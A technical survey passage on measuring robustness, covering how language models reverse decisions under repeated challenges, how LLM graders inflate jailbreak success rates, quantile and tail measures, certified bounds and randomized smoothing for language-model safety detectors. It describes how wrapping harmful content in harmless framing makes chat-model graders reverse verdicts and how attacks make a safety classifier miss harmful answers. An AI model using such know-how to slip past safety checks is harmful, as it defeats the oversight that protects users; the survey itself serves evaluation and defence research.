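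The second test measures whether challenges can steer models towards a particular answer, as well as whether they make models reverse decisions. Its published figures imply that the models reversed about 18 per cent of decisions when the challenge supported the rejected answer, and about 21 per cent when it supported the answer they had already chosen. The challenges therefore made the models less steady without pushing them towards the answer supported. But 18 per cent is far below the 49 per cent for the same kind of challenge in the first test, so the two tests probably differed in some other way as well.

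The combined score, ERS, can be the same for models with different PS and DS. Suppose the challenges support each answer equally often. A model that always adopts the answer a challenge supports has a PS and DS of 0.5 each, while a model that reverses every decision has a PS of 1 and a DS of 0. Both have an ERS of 0.5, although an attacker could control only the first model by naming the answer they want. PS and DS should therefore appear next to ERS.

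An average over challenges also understates what a persistent person can do. When 59 decisions were each challenged three times in a row, 10.2 per cent differed from the original after the first challenge, 39.0 per cent after the second and 18.6 per cent after the third. The average is 22.6 per cent, but 27 of the 59 decisions (46 per cent) changed at least once. Some changes brought the model into line with human preferences, but in the first test, 64 per cent of the reversals with a human label moved it away from them.

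### When the grader decides whether an attack worked

Jailbreak researchers often use a language model to judge whether another model's answers are harmful, and they compute the attack success rate from those judgments. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that false positives, harmless answers that the grader flags as harmful, inflate this rate. Harmful answers that the grader misses lower it.

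*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks language-model graders against 6,642 human labels. The labeled answers came from four models responding to 100 harmful requests under five attacks. People rated each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

An automated grader called StrongREJECT had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, so the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, was 22 per cent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.)

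Four other graders did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. HarmBench's grader was right on 45 per cent of one model's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's. This result applies only to difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already filtered out the many obvious refusals that any grader would get right. But the low precision still matters for a success rate, which counts every flagged answer, including the false positives.

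### Correcting the success rate

The audit corrects the reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. With a precision of 22 per cent, a reported success rate of 80 per cent becomes 17.6 per cent. In one comparison, the correction reversed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request and so gives the grader many chances to make a mistake, had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate.

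The audit also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71 per cent for five flagged answers and 92 per cent for ten. Independence is a weak assumption, however, because if a model never complies with a particular request, all ten flagged answers are errors. Having a person read the flagged answers until one proves harmful avoids this problem.

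The third remedy is to choose requests that are easier to grade. The audit's ReliableBench contains 41 of the 100 requests, on which the graders' average accuracy was 70 per cent. For all 100, the paper gives 57 per cent in one place and 53 in another. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the audit selected the requests using the graders' measured accuracy. Testing only on these requests also gives little information about the harder ones. Another set, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four graders judged correctly. The graders often made the same mistakes, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

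Precision corrects only for false positives. The audit's annotators did not label answers that StrongREJECT considered safe, so the number of missed harmful answers is unknown. Recall, the share of harmful answers that a grader catches, completes the correction:

harmful answers = flagged answers × precision / recall

A grader's missed harmful answers can far outnumber its false flags. On 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation data, a classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65. At these rates, 200 harmful answers would produce about 233 flags from the classifier but as few as 13 from a chat model. Multiplying by precision lowers the classifier's count to 195, close to the true 200, but moves the chat model's count slightly further from it.

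These precisions are far higher than the audit's 22 per cent partly because precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose a grader catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful, its precision is 95 per cent. If only 20 are harmful, its precision is 29 per cent. A precision measured on balanced validation data therefore can't be used to correct the success rate of an attack that rarely works.

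A grader's average error on ordinary answers also doesn't limit how much error a deliberate attack can cause. Adding harmless framing around the same harmful content made the chat models reverse 57 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts. The classifier reversed at most 6.7 per cent under that attack, but an attack using its internal weights made it miss 21 of 30 harmful answers it had confidently caught before.

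## What can be measured between the average and the worst case?

An evaluator who has tried many perturbations on one input can also summarise the score shifts with measures that fall between the average and the maximum. These measures either give large shifts more weight or use only the largest shifts.

### One large shift in a thousand

The common choices are quantiles, tail means and means of order q.

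- A quantile is a level that a given share of the shifts doesn't exceed. The 99th percentile is the smallest value that at least 99 per cent of the shifts stay at or below.
- A tail mean is the average of the largest shifts, such as the worst 1 per cent.
- A mean of order q raises the size of each shift to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root.

For m equally likely perturbations, the last of these is

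mean of order q = [(|s₁|^q + … + |sₘ|^q) / m]^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the mean absolute shift. As q grows, large shifts count for more, and the result approaches the maximum absolute shift. The formula ignores signs, so an evaluator who cares about only one direction should first set shifts in the other direction to zero.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely perturbations shift a score by 0.01 and the last one shifts it by 0.9:

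| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of order 1 | 0.011 |
| Mean of order 2 | 0.030 |
| Mean of order 10 | 0.45 |
| Maximum (q infinite) | 0.9 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 1 per cent | 0.099 |

The large shift doesn't affect the 99th percentile. Up to ten perturbations could shift the score by 0.9 without changing this percentile, but an eleventh would raise it to 0.9. The tail mean averages the large shift with nine small ones, so ten shifts of 0.099, none of them serious, would give the same result. The mean of order 10 would also be 0.45 if every perturbation shifted the score by 0.45. The maximum gives the size of the large shift but not its rarity, and the ordinary mean is almost the same as it would be without the large shift.

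If a share p of the perturbations causes a shift of size S and the rest cause almost no shift, the mean of order q is about S × p^(1/q). The mean is about half of S when q = log₂(1/p), which is about 10 if the shift occurs once in 1,000 draws and about 20 if it occurs once in a million.

### Means of order q for image classifiers

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose means of order q as a scale for robustness. They take these means of the loss, which is never negative, and then average over the inputs. They argue that the worst case is too extreme for most purposes and the average is not demanding enough. A worst case is not even meaningful for noise with no size limit, such as Gaussian noise, because the perturbed image can be arbitrarily far from the original.

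When q is large, a few rare perturbations determine the mean of order q, and random sampling seldom finds them. An estimate from 500 random perturbations cannot exceed the largest of their losses. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, which starts from ordinary random perturbations and gradually favours those with a high loss. A random walk guided by the gradient moves from one perturbation to the next, and the geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates the mean of order q.

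The table gives their estimates for three CIFAR-10 classifiers under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Lower is better:

| Training images | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Attacked | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The classifier trained with random noise is best at orders 1 and 10, and the one trained on attacked images is best at order 100 and above. Measuring only the average and the worst case would show that the ranking reverses, but not that it does so between orders 10 and 100.

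However, order 100 is already very far from ordinary noise. By the rule above, it would give half the size of a loss that occurs once in 10³⁰ draws. The orders that describe accidents are therefore near the low end of the scale, where the noise-trained classifier does better.

Random sampling gave 1.216 instead of 4.991 for the first classifier at order 1,000. It did much better when Rice and colleagues replaced pixel noise with flips, small rotations, scaling and crops. For a classifier with ordinary training, it then gave 3.865, compared with 4.889 from path sampling and 5.625 for the largest losses found. These transformations have only a few adjustable values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so random sampling covers far more of the possibilities.

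### Correct under most perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues object that the order q has no clear relationship to how robust a model is, which makes q difficult to choose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. The log₂ rule gives q a meaning in the simplest case, where one loss is large and many are small, but real losses rarely follow that pattern.

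Probabilistic robustness falls between the average and the worst case. It requires a model to classify an input correctly under most perturbations. The evaluator chooses a noise distribution and a tolerance ρ, and an input passes if the model is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, the model may fail on one perturbation in a hundred. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains that average-case robustness measures the chance of a consistent prediction under noise, while adversarial robustness only indicates whether that chance is below 1.

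For a general loss, the corresponding measure is a quantile, the level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. Quantiles are hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on the tail mean, known in finance as conditional value at risk. The tail mean is never smaller than the quantile (0.099 against 0.01 in the example), so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the quantile. For each training image, their algorithm draws random perturbations and adjusts a threshold until a share ρ of the losses exceeds it. It then updates the model to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the threshold.

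The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with uniform noise and attacks both limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DALE is a variant of adversarial training:

| Training method | Unchanged images | Average under noise | Right on at least 99% of noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 84.69 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
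| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

On the 99 per cent test, probabilistic training scored 5.65 points higher than DALE, the next best method, slightly less than the paper's claim of "more than six". It also kept nearly all of the accuracy on unchanged images that adversarial training loses. But under attack its accuracy was below 1 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. On handwritten digits the gain was much smaller. Probabilistic training scored 98.54 per cent on the noise test, compared with 98.34 for adversarial training, and 26.03 per cent under attack, compared with 94.45.

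Later work is more favourable to adversarial training. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving probabilistic robustness, notes that adversarial training often improves it as a "free by-product". In Robey and colleagues' own results, PGD training also beats ordinary training on the 99 per cent test, although it makes more mistakes on unchanged images.

They also prove, for a simple problem with two classes, that probabilistic robustness with any tolerance above zero barely reduces accuracy when inputs have many dimensions. The loss of accuracy from full adversarial robustness doesn't disappear. The result supports their method, but it also shows that probabilistic robustness is a weak requirement in high dimensions, where most of the effect of random noise cancels out, as it did for the linear score.

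Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the tolerance is one more number to justify and that no finite sample can verify the result. If 2 per cent of the perturbations of an image fool the model, 100 random draws contain at most one failure about 40 per cent of the time, so the image would often pass a test with a 1 per cent tolerance by luck. An evaluator needs 299 draws without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below one in a million. Mu and Lim find the resulting claim confusing because it is a probability about a probability. Their complaint about readability is fair, but any estimate from random samples, including a plain average, has the same uncertainty.

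### The result depends on the chosen noise

Quantiles, tail means and means of order q all require a probability for each perturbation. The example with 1,000 perturbations assumed that they were equally likely. The next table keeps the model and the perturbations the same but changes how often the harmful one occurs:

| Measure | Once in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
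| Mean | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Mean of order 10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the worst 1 per cent | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the maximum stays the same when the probabilities of the perturbations change, because it depends only on which perturbations are possible. It still requires an assumption about the perturbation budget.

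Levene and Harris's noise-based limit on a network's error is a quantile of this kind. They add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs, scaled to how much each input normally varies, and take the 95th percentile of the mean squared error over repeated draws. Because the result depends on the noise level σ, they plot it for values of σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The curve is more informative than the result at a single noise level, but it still assumes Gaussian noise.

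Levene and Harris also average over the data before taking the percentile. In their test on 1,000 handwritten digits, random variation across images would largely cancel within each draw, so the 95th percentile should be close to the average. It would reveal little about a rare but severe error on one image. To find such errors, an evaluator would take the percentile for each image before averaging.

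### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Engineers rarely know exactly what noise a system will meet. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) replaces the single noise distribution with a set of distributions and looks for the one under which the model is right least often.

They prove that this lowest probability lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and adversarial robustness. If the set contains every possible distribution, it includes one that always produces the most harmful perturbation, so the measure equals adversarial robustness. How close the result is to the worst case therefore depends on the size of the set.

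In practice, the method searches among mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions, usually seven. A small neural network sets the centre, spread and weight of each. The method generates the noise at low resolution, enlarges it to the size of the image and limits it to the perturbation budget. It trains the noise generator for 50 passes through the data, with the classifier frozen, and then measures how often new images are still classified correctly when noise drawn at random from the generator is added to them.

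With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, a ResNet18 classifier was right on 76.29 per cent of such draws on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent under Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise (which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise) and zero under AutoAttack. These percentages count only images that the classifier gets right without noise. Across twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, accuracy was 52 to 87 per cent under the method, 83 to 97 per cent under uniform noise, and at most 0.02 per cent under AutoAttack.

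Wang and colleagues also varied what the noise generator could use. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the same classifier, with a shorter PGD attack for comparison:

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned noise, the same for every image | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned noise that depends on the correct label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
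| Learned noise that depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned noise that depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

Noise that may depend on more information should do at least as much damage, because the generator can ignore the extra information. Wang and colleagues prove a result to this effect. But in their table, noise at 16/255 that depends on both the label and the image does less damage than noise that depends on the label alone, which contradicts their conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate. So the search missed worse distributions, and the main result of about 76 per cent is at least 11 points too high as an estimate of the lowest value.

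The error can also distort comparisons between models. ResNet50 scored 86.81 per cent when the search used image features from ResNet50, but 80.12 per cent with features from ResNet18. More than half of its apparent lead over ResNet18 came from a weaker search. Wang and colleagues call their estimates conservative, and the estimates are lower than those for standard noise. Like the result of an attack, however, they are only an upper limit on the model's robustness.

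The right amount of information to use in choosing the noise also depends on where the noise comes from. A camera's vibration doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, so it is best modeled by drawing noise from the same distribution for every image. Noise that depends on the correct label is closer to an attacker who chooses a type of noise for each class but draws the specific noise at random.

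### Do successful attacks predict failures under random noise?

Safety engineers sometimes run attacks even when they expect only accidental noise, because an attack is quicker than testing millions of random perturbations. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, preprint, January 2026) examines whether this shortcut works.

He defines an image's perturbation risk as the probability that a random perturbation of a fixed size makes the model misclassify it. He estimates this risk by drawing Gaussian noise, rescaling it to the chosen size and counting the errors. This makes every direction equally likely for ℓ2 distances, but only approximately so for ℓ∞.

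Random search is much less effective than deliberate attacks, even with a very large number of attempts. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image on ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and counted an image as broken if any of them worked. This broke far fewer images than attacks did, except when large perturbations were allowed. If all 700,000 attempts on an image fail, its perturbation risk (the chance that a random perturbation breaks it) is below about 4 in a million at 95 per cent confidence, but an attack may still break it within a few steps.

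Rossolini then mixes the attack with noise. Let v be the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, and z be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each value in the image. He computes

κv + z

and rescales the result to the size of the attack. With κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The share of these mixtures that fool the model is the directional perturbation risk. If it is high at a small κ, the attack has found a wide region of errors. If it rises only at a large κ, the region is narrow, and a small deviation from the attack's direction restores the right answer.

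As a reference point, he uses the fourth root of the number of values in the image, written κ*, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The table shows his results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Success rate | Directional risk at κ* | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
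| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD caused an error on every image, but those errors disappeared in 97 per cent of the mixtures at κ*. The one-step method caused errors on fewer images but found much wider regions. Rossolini's own directional noisy attack averages the gradient at each step over ten noisy versions of the current perturbation, which steers it towards directions that still cause errors when noise is added.

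The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-32 at the same budget, PGD had a success rate of 100 per cent and a directional risk of 3.2 per cent at κ*, while the one-step method had a success rate of 73.7 per cent and a directional risk of 10 per cent. Rossolini concludes that a success rate alone can mislead anyone interested in random noise, and that a weak attack may be more informative than a strong one.

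The first conclusion is well supported, but the figures at κ* are not failure rates under random noise. Rossolini considers κ* close to noise because the noise in an ImageNet mixture is about 20 times as long as the part that comes from the attack. But the noise is spread over 150,528 values and has a standard deviation of only 1 along the attack's direction, so the mixture at κ* moves the image almost 20 standard deviations in that direction. The probability that pure noise would move it that far is roughly 1 in 10⁸⁶. On CIFAR-10, the probability is about 1 in 20 trillion.

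Rossolini describes κ* as a convenient reference point, not a universal choice. He also shows that images with a high risk at κ* still tend to have a high risk under pure noise, although this relationship weakens quickly as κ rises further. The measure can therefore help find the more fragile images, but it cannot predict how often they will fail.

A model's confidence may also help in deciding which images to check when the only threat is noise, although it is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. At κ = 5, the images with a high risk were mostly those the model had classified with low confidence, and confident predictions were largely safe. Many confident predictions became vulnerable only at κ = 50 or more. For ViT-B, a transformer network, no image with a confidence above 0.8 had a risk of 50 per cent or more at κ = 20.

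A failed attack is also better evidence about the effect of random noise than a successful one. If a strong search finds no error within the perturbation budget, random noise of the same size is unlikely to cause one. A successful attack shows only that an error exists, and it may require a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce.

### When a rare failure matters

An attacker can search for a perturbation that random noise would rarely produce. Robey and colleagues' model passed the 99 per cent noise test on 88.55 per cent of images, but its accuracy under PGD was only 0.71 per cent. No quantile or tail mean under noise would have revealed this weakness. Reliability under noise does not protect an ordinary model from attacks, but randomized smoothing can turn it into protection by classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking a vote.

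When the only threat is accidental noise, training for the worst case can make a system less reliable. In the same experiment, the model with PGD training made about 16 errors per 100 noisy images, and the one with probabilistic training made about 6. For a camera that nobody wants to fool, choosing PGD training would mean about ten more errors per 100 noisy images to prevent failures that may never happen.

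Rare failures become likely if a system runs for long enough. A camera that records 30 frames a second, with new noise in each, makes about 700,000 draws in six and a half hours. If one perturbation in 1,000 shifts the score by 0.9, as in the first example, such a shift occurs about every 33 seconds, although the 99th percentile is only 0.01. The owner should therefore choose the tolerance based on the number of frames and the harm one error can do. A tolerance of 1 per cent allows an error every three or four seconds, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for braking a car.

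## Can the largest possible shift be guaranteed?

An attack shows that a score can move at least a certain distance. A mathematical proof can show that it moves no further than some limit, called the certified bound. The bound holds for every perturbation in the threat model, including those nobody has tried, so the true worst case lies between the two results:

largest shift found ≤ true worst-case shift ≤ certified bound

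If an attack raises a score by 0.30 and a proof limits the rise to 0.35, the evaluator knows the worst case to within 0.05. If the proof only limits the rise to 0.90, the worst case could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. A stronger attack raises the lower end of this range and a better proof lowers the upper end, but neither changes the model.

### A score with a known worst case

A small example shows all three quantities. ReLU, a function used in many networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the score is

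s(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs start at 0, and an attacker who wants a higher score may move each by up to 0.1 in either direction. Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so the score is the distance between the inputs. They are furthest apart at 0.1 and −0.1, so the true worst-case shift is 0.2.

A gradient step from the centre finds a shift of 0. ReLU has a corner at zero, where software usually takes the slope to be 0, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. A random start would solve the problem here, because once x₁ is slightly above x₂, gradient steps move them further apart until the score reaches 0.2.

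Interval bounds instead err by overestimating the largest shift. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of x₂ − x₁. Adding the two upper limits gives 0.4, which is a valid bound but twice the true value, because the calculation doesn't account for the two terms being unable to both equal 0.2 at once.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep a score can be. It guarantees that

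|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L × (size of δ)

If the score has a Lipschitz constant of L = 3, a perturbation with a budget of 0.1 can't move it by more than 0.3. When the budget is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, L is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries anywhere in the region considered. For a linear score, L is the sum of the absolute weights, and the bound is exact.

The same idea can guarantee that a small enough perturbation won't change the predicted label. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) gives the general form, which divides the gap between two classes' scores by the Lipschitz constant of that gap. If the gap is 0.6 and its constant is 3, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can close it.

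L is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies together a limit for each layer. In the example, the layer that computes the two differences can double the size of a change, and the layer that adds the two results can double it again. The product is 4, which gives a bound of 0.4, although the true constant is 2. These errors multiply with depth, so if each of a network's ten layers is overestimated by a factor of 2, the bound is 1,024 times too large. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation, can give tighter constants, but Li and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks.

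### Intervals, straight lines and separate cases

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, layer by layer. It takes only a few times as much computation as running the model normally. It is exact for a single linear layer, but in later layers it treats related numbers as if they could vary independently, so the limits soon become too wide.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of some of these relationships by placing straight lines above and below each ReLU. In the example, let t = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range,

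ReLU(t) ≤ 0.5t + 0.1

ReLU(−t) ≤ −0.5t + 0.1

Adding the two lines cancels t and leaves 0.2, the exact answer. For most networks, though, some gap remains between each line and the curve.

A verifier can close that gap by treating the two sides of a ReLU's corner as separate cases. If t is positive, the second term in the example is zero and the first is at most 0.2. If t is negative, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.2. Even plain intervals then give a bound of 0.2. This method, called branch and bound, is exact if it runs for long enough, but 1,000 undecided ReLUs could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore split only where it seems to help and drop a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

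### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task has a network, a property and a time limit. The property may be that a label never changes under perturbations within a given budget, or that a numerical output stays within a certain range. The tool must prove the property, produce a counterexample or give up. An evaluator can bound a score shift by using a tool to check whether the shift ever exceeds 0.4, then 0.3, and so on.

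Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted a year earlier. These were the four leading tools on the main set of benchmarks:

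| Tool | Points | Properties proven | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible, and it applies the conditions of each case throughout the calculation. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact optimisation program.

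The last column matters because errors in the software can make a certificate wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result, a category that also includes missing counterexamples. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. Some benchmarks test the tools themselves. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find, so that a tool can't pass by running an attack and declaring the network safe when the attack fails. Another benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as neural networks.

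Rounding can also affect the result. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, so a case very close to the limit may come out differently on different machines. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount. One tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it with such an input, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the limits exactly. A longer-term goal is to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

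### How much remains unproven

One benchmark in the competition comes from networks that its designers trained to be easy to verify, using interval bounds as part of the training. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent:

| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Correct on unchanged images | Proven robust | Timed out | Range for true robust accuracy |
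|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.0–72.6 |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.3–74.6 |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.5–36.8 |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.6–35.9 |

The last column adds the timeouts to the proven images, assuming the verifier settled every other image. At a budget of 2/255, the standard network has more proven images, but the wide network could still be more robust. A ranking by certified accuracy therefore partly reflects how easy each network is to verify.

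Certified networks are also much less accurate on unchanged images. The strongest CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench snapshot described earlier classified 93.27 per cent of unchanged images correctly and 71.07 per cent under attack at 8/255, though the second figure is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. The best certified network in the table classifies 57.19 per cent of unchanged images correctly, 36 percentage points less, and has a proven accuracy of at least 35.49 per cent under attack at the same budget.

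Larger and more complicated networks are even harder to verify. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. The designers also removed nearly all the images that were easy to settle, either because PGD with 1,000 restarts fooled the model or because a simple linear bound proved it safe.

### Guaranteeing an averaged score

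Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers by replacing the score with a different one. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy and averages the results:

g(x) = average of s(x + noise)

The average score over noisy copies of an input changes gradually even if the original score jumps, because after a small change to the input, most of the noisy copies could just as easily have come from the original input.

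For Gaussian noise, this gives an exact formula. Suppose the original score always lies between 0 and 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If the smoothed score is g before the attack, then afterwards it is

at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − ε/σ)

at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + ε/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a smoothed score of 0.90, noise σ of 0.5 and a budget ε of 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282 and ε/σ is 0.5. Subtracting gives 0.782, and Φ(0.782) is 0.783, so no perturbation within the budget can lower the smoothed score below 0.783. Adding instead of subtracting shows that none can raise it above 0.963.

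Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive this limit by finding the worst-case original model. Its average score around the input must be 0.90, but its high and low scores can fall anywhere. The worst such model scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. For the average to be 0.90, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. If an attacker moves the input 0.25 straight towards the boundary, the distance falls to 0.39, or 0.78 standard deviations, and 78.3 per cent of the noisy copies still score 1.

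Since such a model is possible, nobody can prove a tighter limit from the smoothed score alone. A real network will usually do better than this worst case, but proving this takes more information about the network.

The formula also works for scores on other bounded scales. For an image-quality model that gives ratings from 1 to 5, the evaluator subtracts 1 from each rating and divides by 4. A smoothed rating of 4.60 becomes 0.90, and with the same noise and budget, the smoothed rating must stay between 4.13 and 4.85. Raw logits have no fixed limits, so this formula doesn't apply to them.

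### What the smoothing guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed score. A service that returns the original model's score may still give the image 1.00 and an almost identical image 0.00. If a service instead returns the model's score on a single noisy copy, the guarantee covers the average of that score over the noise, but any one score can be far from the average.

Nobody can average over every possible noise pattern either, so evaluators estimate the smoothed score from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. Suppose the original model always returns 0 or 1, and it returns 1 on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. At 99 per cent confidence, the true smoothed score is at least about 0.876, and the guaranteed minimum drops from 0.783 to 0.744. If the model returned 1 on 90,000 of 100,000 copies, the guaranteed minimum would be 0.779. The attacker can't weaken the guarantee by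 searching harder, but there is up to a 1 per cent chance that a misleading sample made the stated limit too high.

For a classifier, the usual question is how far an attacker can move before the label might change. If p is the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the winning class, the label is safe up to an ℓ2 distance of

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64, which equals the distance to the boundary in the derivation. This formula gives no guarantee when p is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a version that also uses the runner-up's share can still give a useful radius. If the winner has 45 per cent and the runner-up 20 per cent, the radius is 0.18.

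More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies of 81.3, 68.7 and 51.5 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a radius of 0.75, the certified accuracies are 32.4, 34.0 and 29.4 per cent. The best σ therefore depends on the perturbation size the user wants to withstand, and none of the three gives strong protection at a radius of 0.75.

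### Language models

Text needs a different kind of noise because a number can't be added to a word. A smoothed detector masks or replaces random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and averages the model's scores over many altered versions of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues estimated both upper and lower limits on the robustness of language models. With most of the deterministic defences they tested, models under attack refused nearly 0 per cent of 50 harmful requests, while with randomized defences they still refused 62 to 88 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider the higher figures loose upper limits on robustness, because randomness can obstruct the attack's search.

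The certificates cover far smaller changes than the attacks made. A GPT-4o safety detector smoothed by replacing random tokens had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions, whereas the attacks added 20 tokens. With the same kind of noise, detectors built on three smaller models had average radii of 1.02 to 1.86. The systems also differ, since the attacks targeted a chat model's refusals and the certificates apply to a detector that only judges whether a request is harmful. The worst case for the randomized defences therefore remains largely unknown.

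Even a radius of two says little about how far the detector's score can move. Suppose the detector masks each token with probability β, and an attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise hides every changed token, and the detector then reads the same text as it would have without the attack. Nothing guarantees its score in the remaining cases, so

smoothed score after the attack ≥ smoothed score before − (1 − βᵈ)

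With β = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, and a smoothed score of 0.995, the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Tokens changed | Guaranteed minimum score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 |

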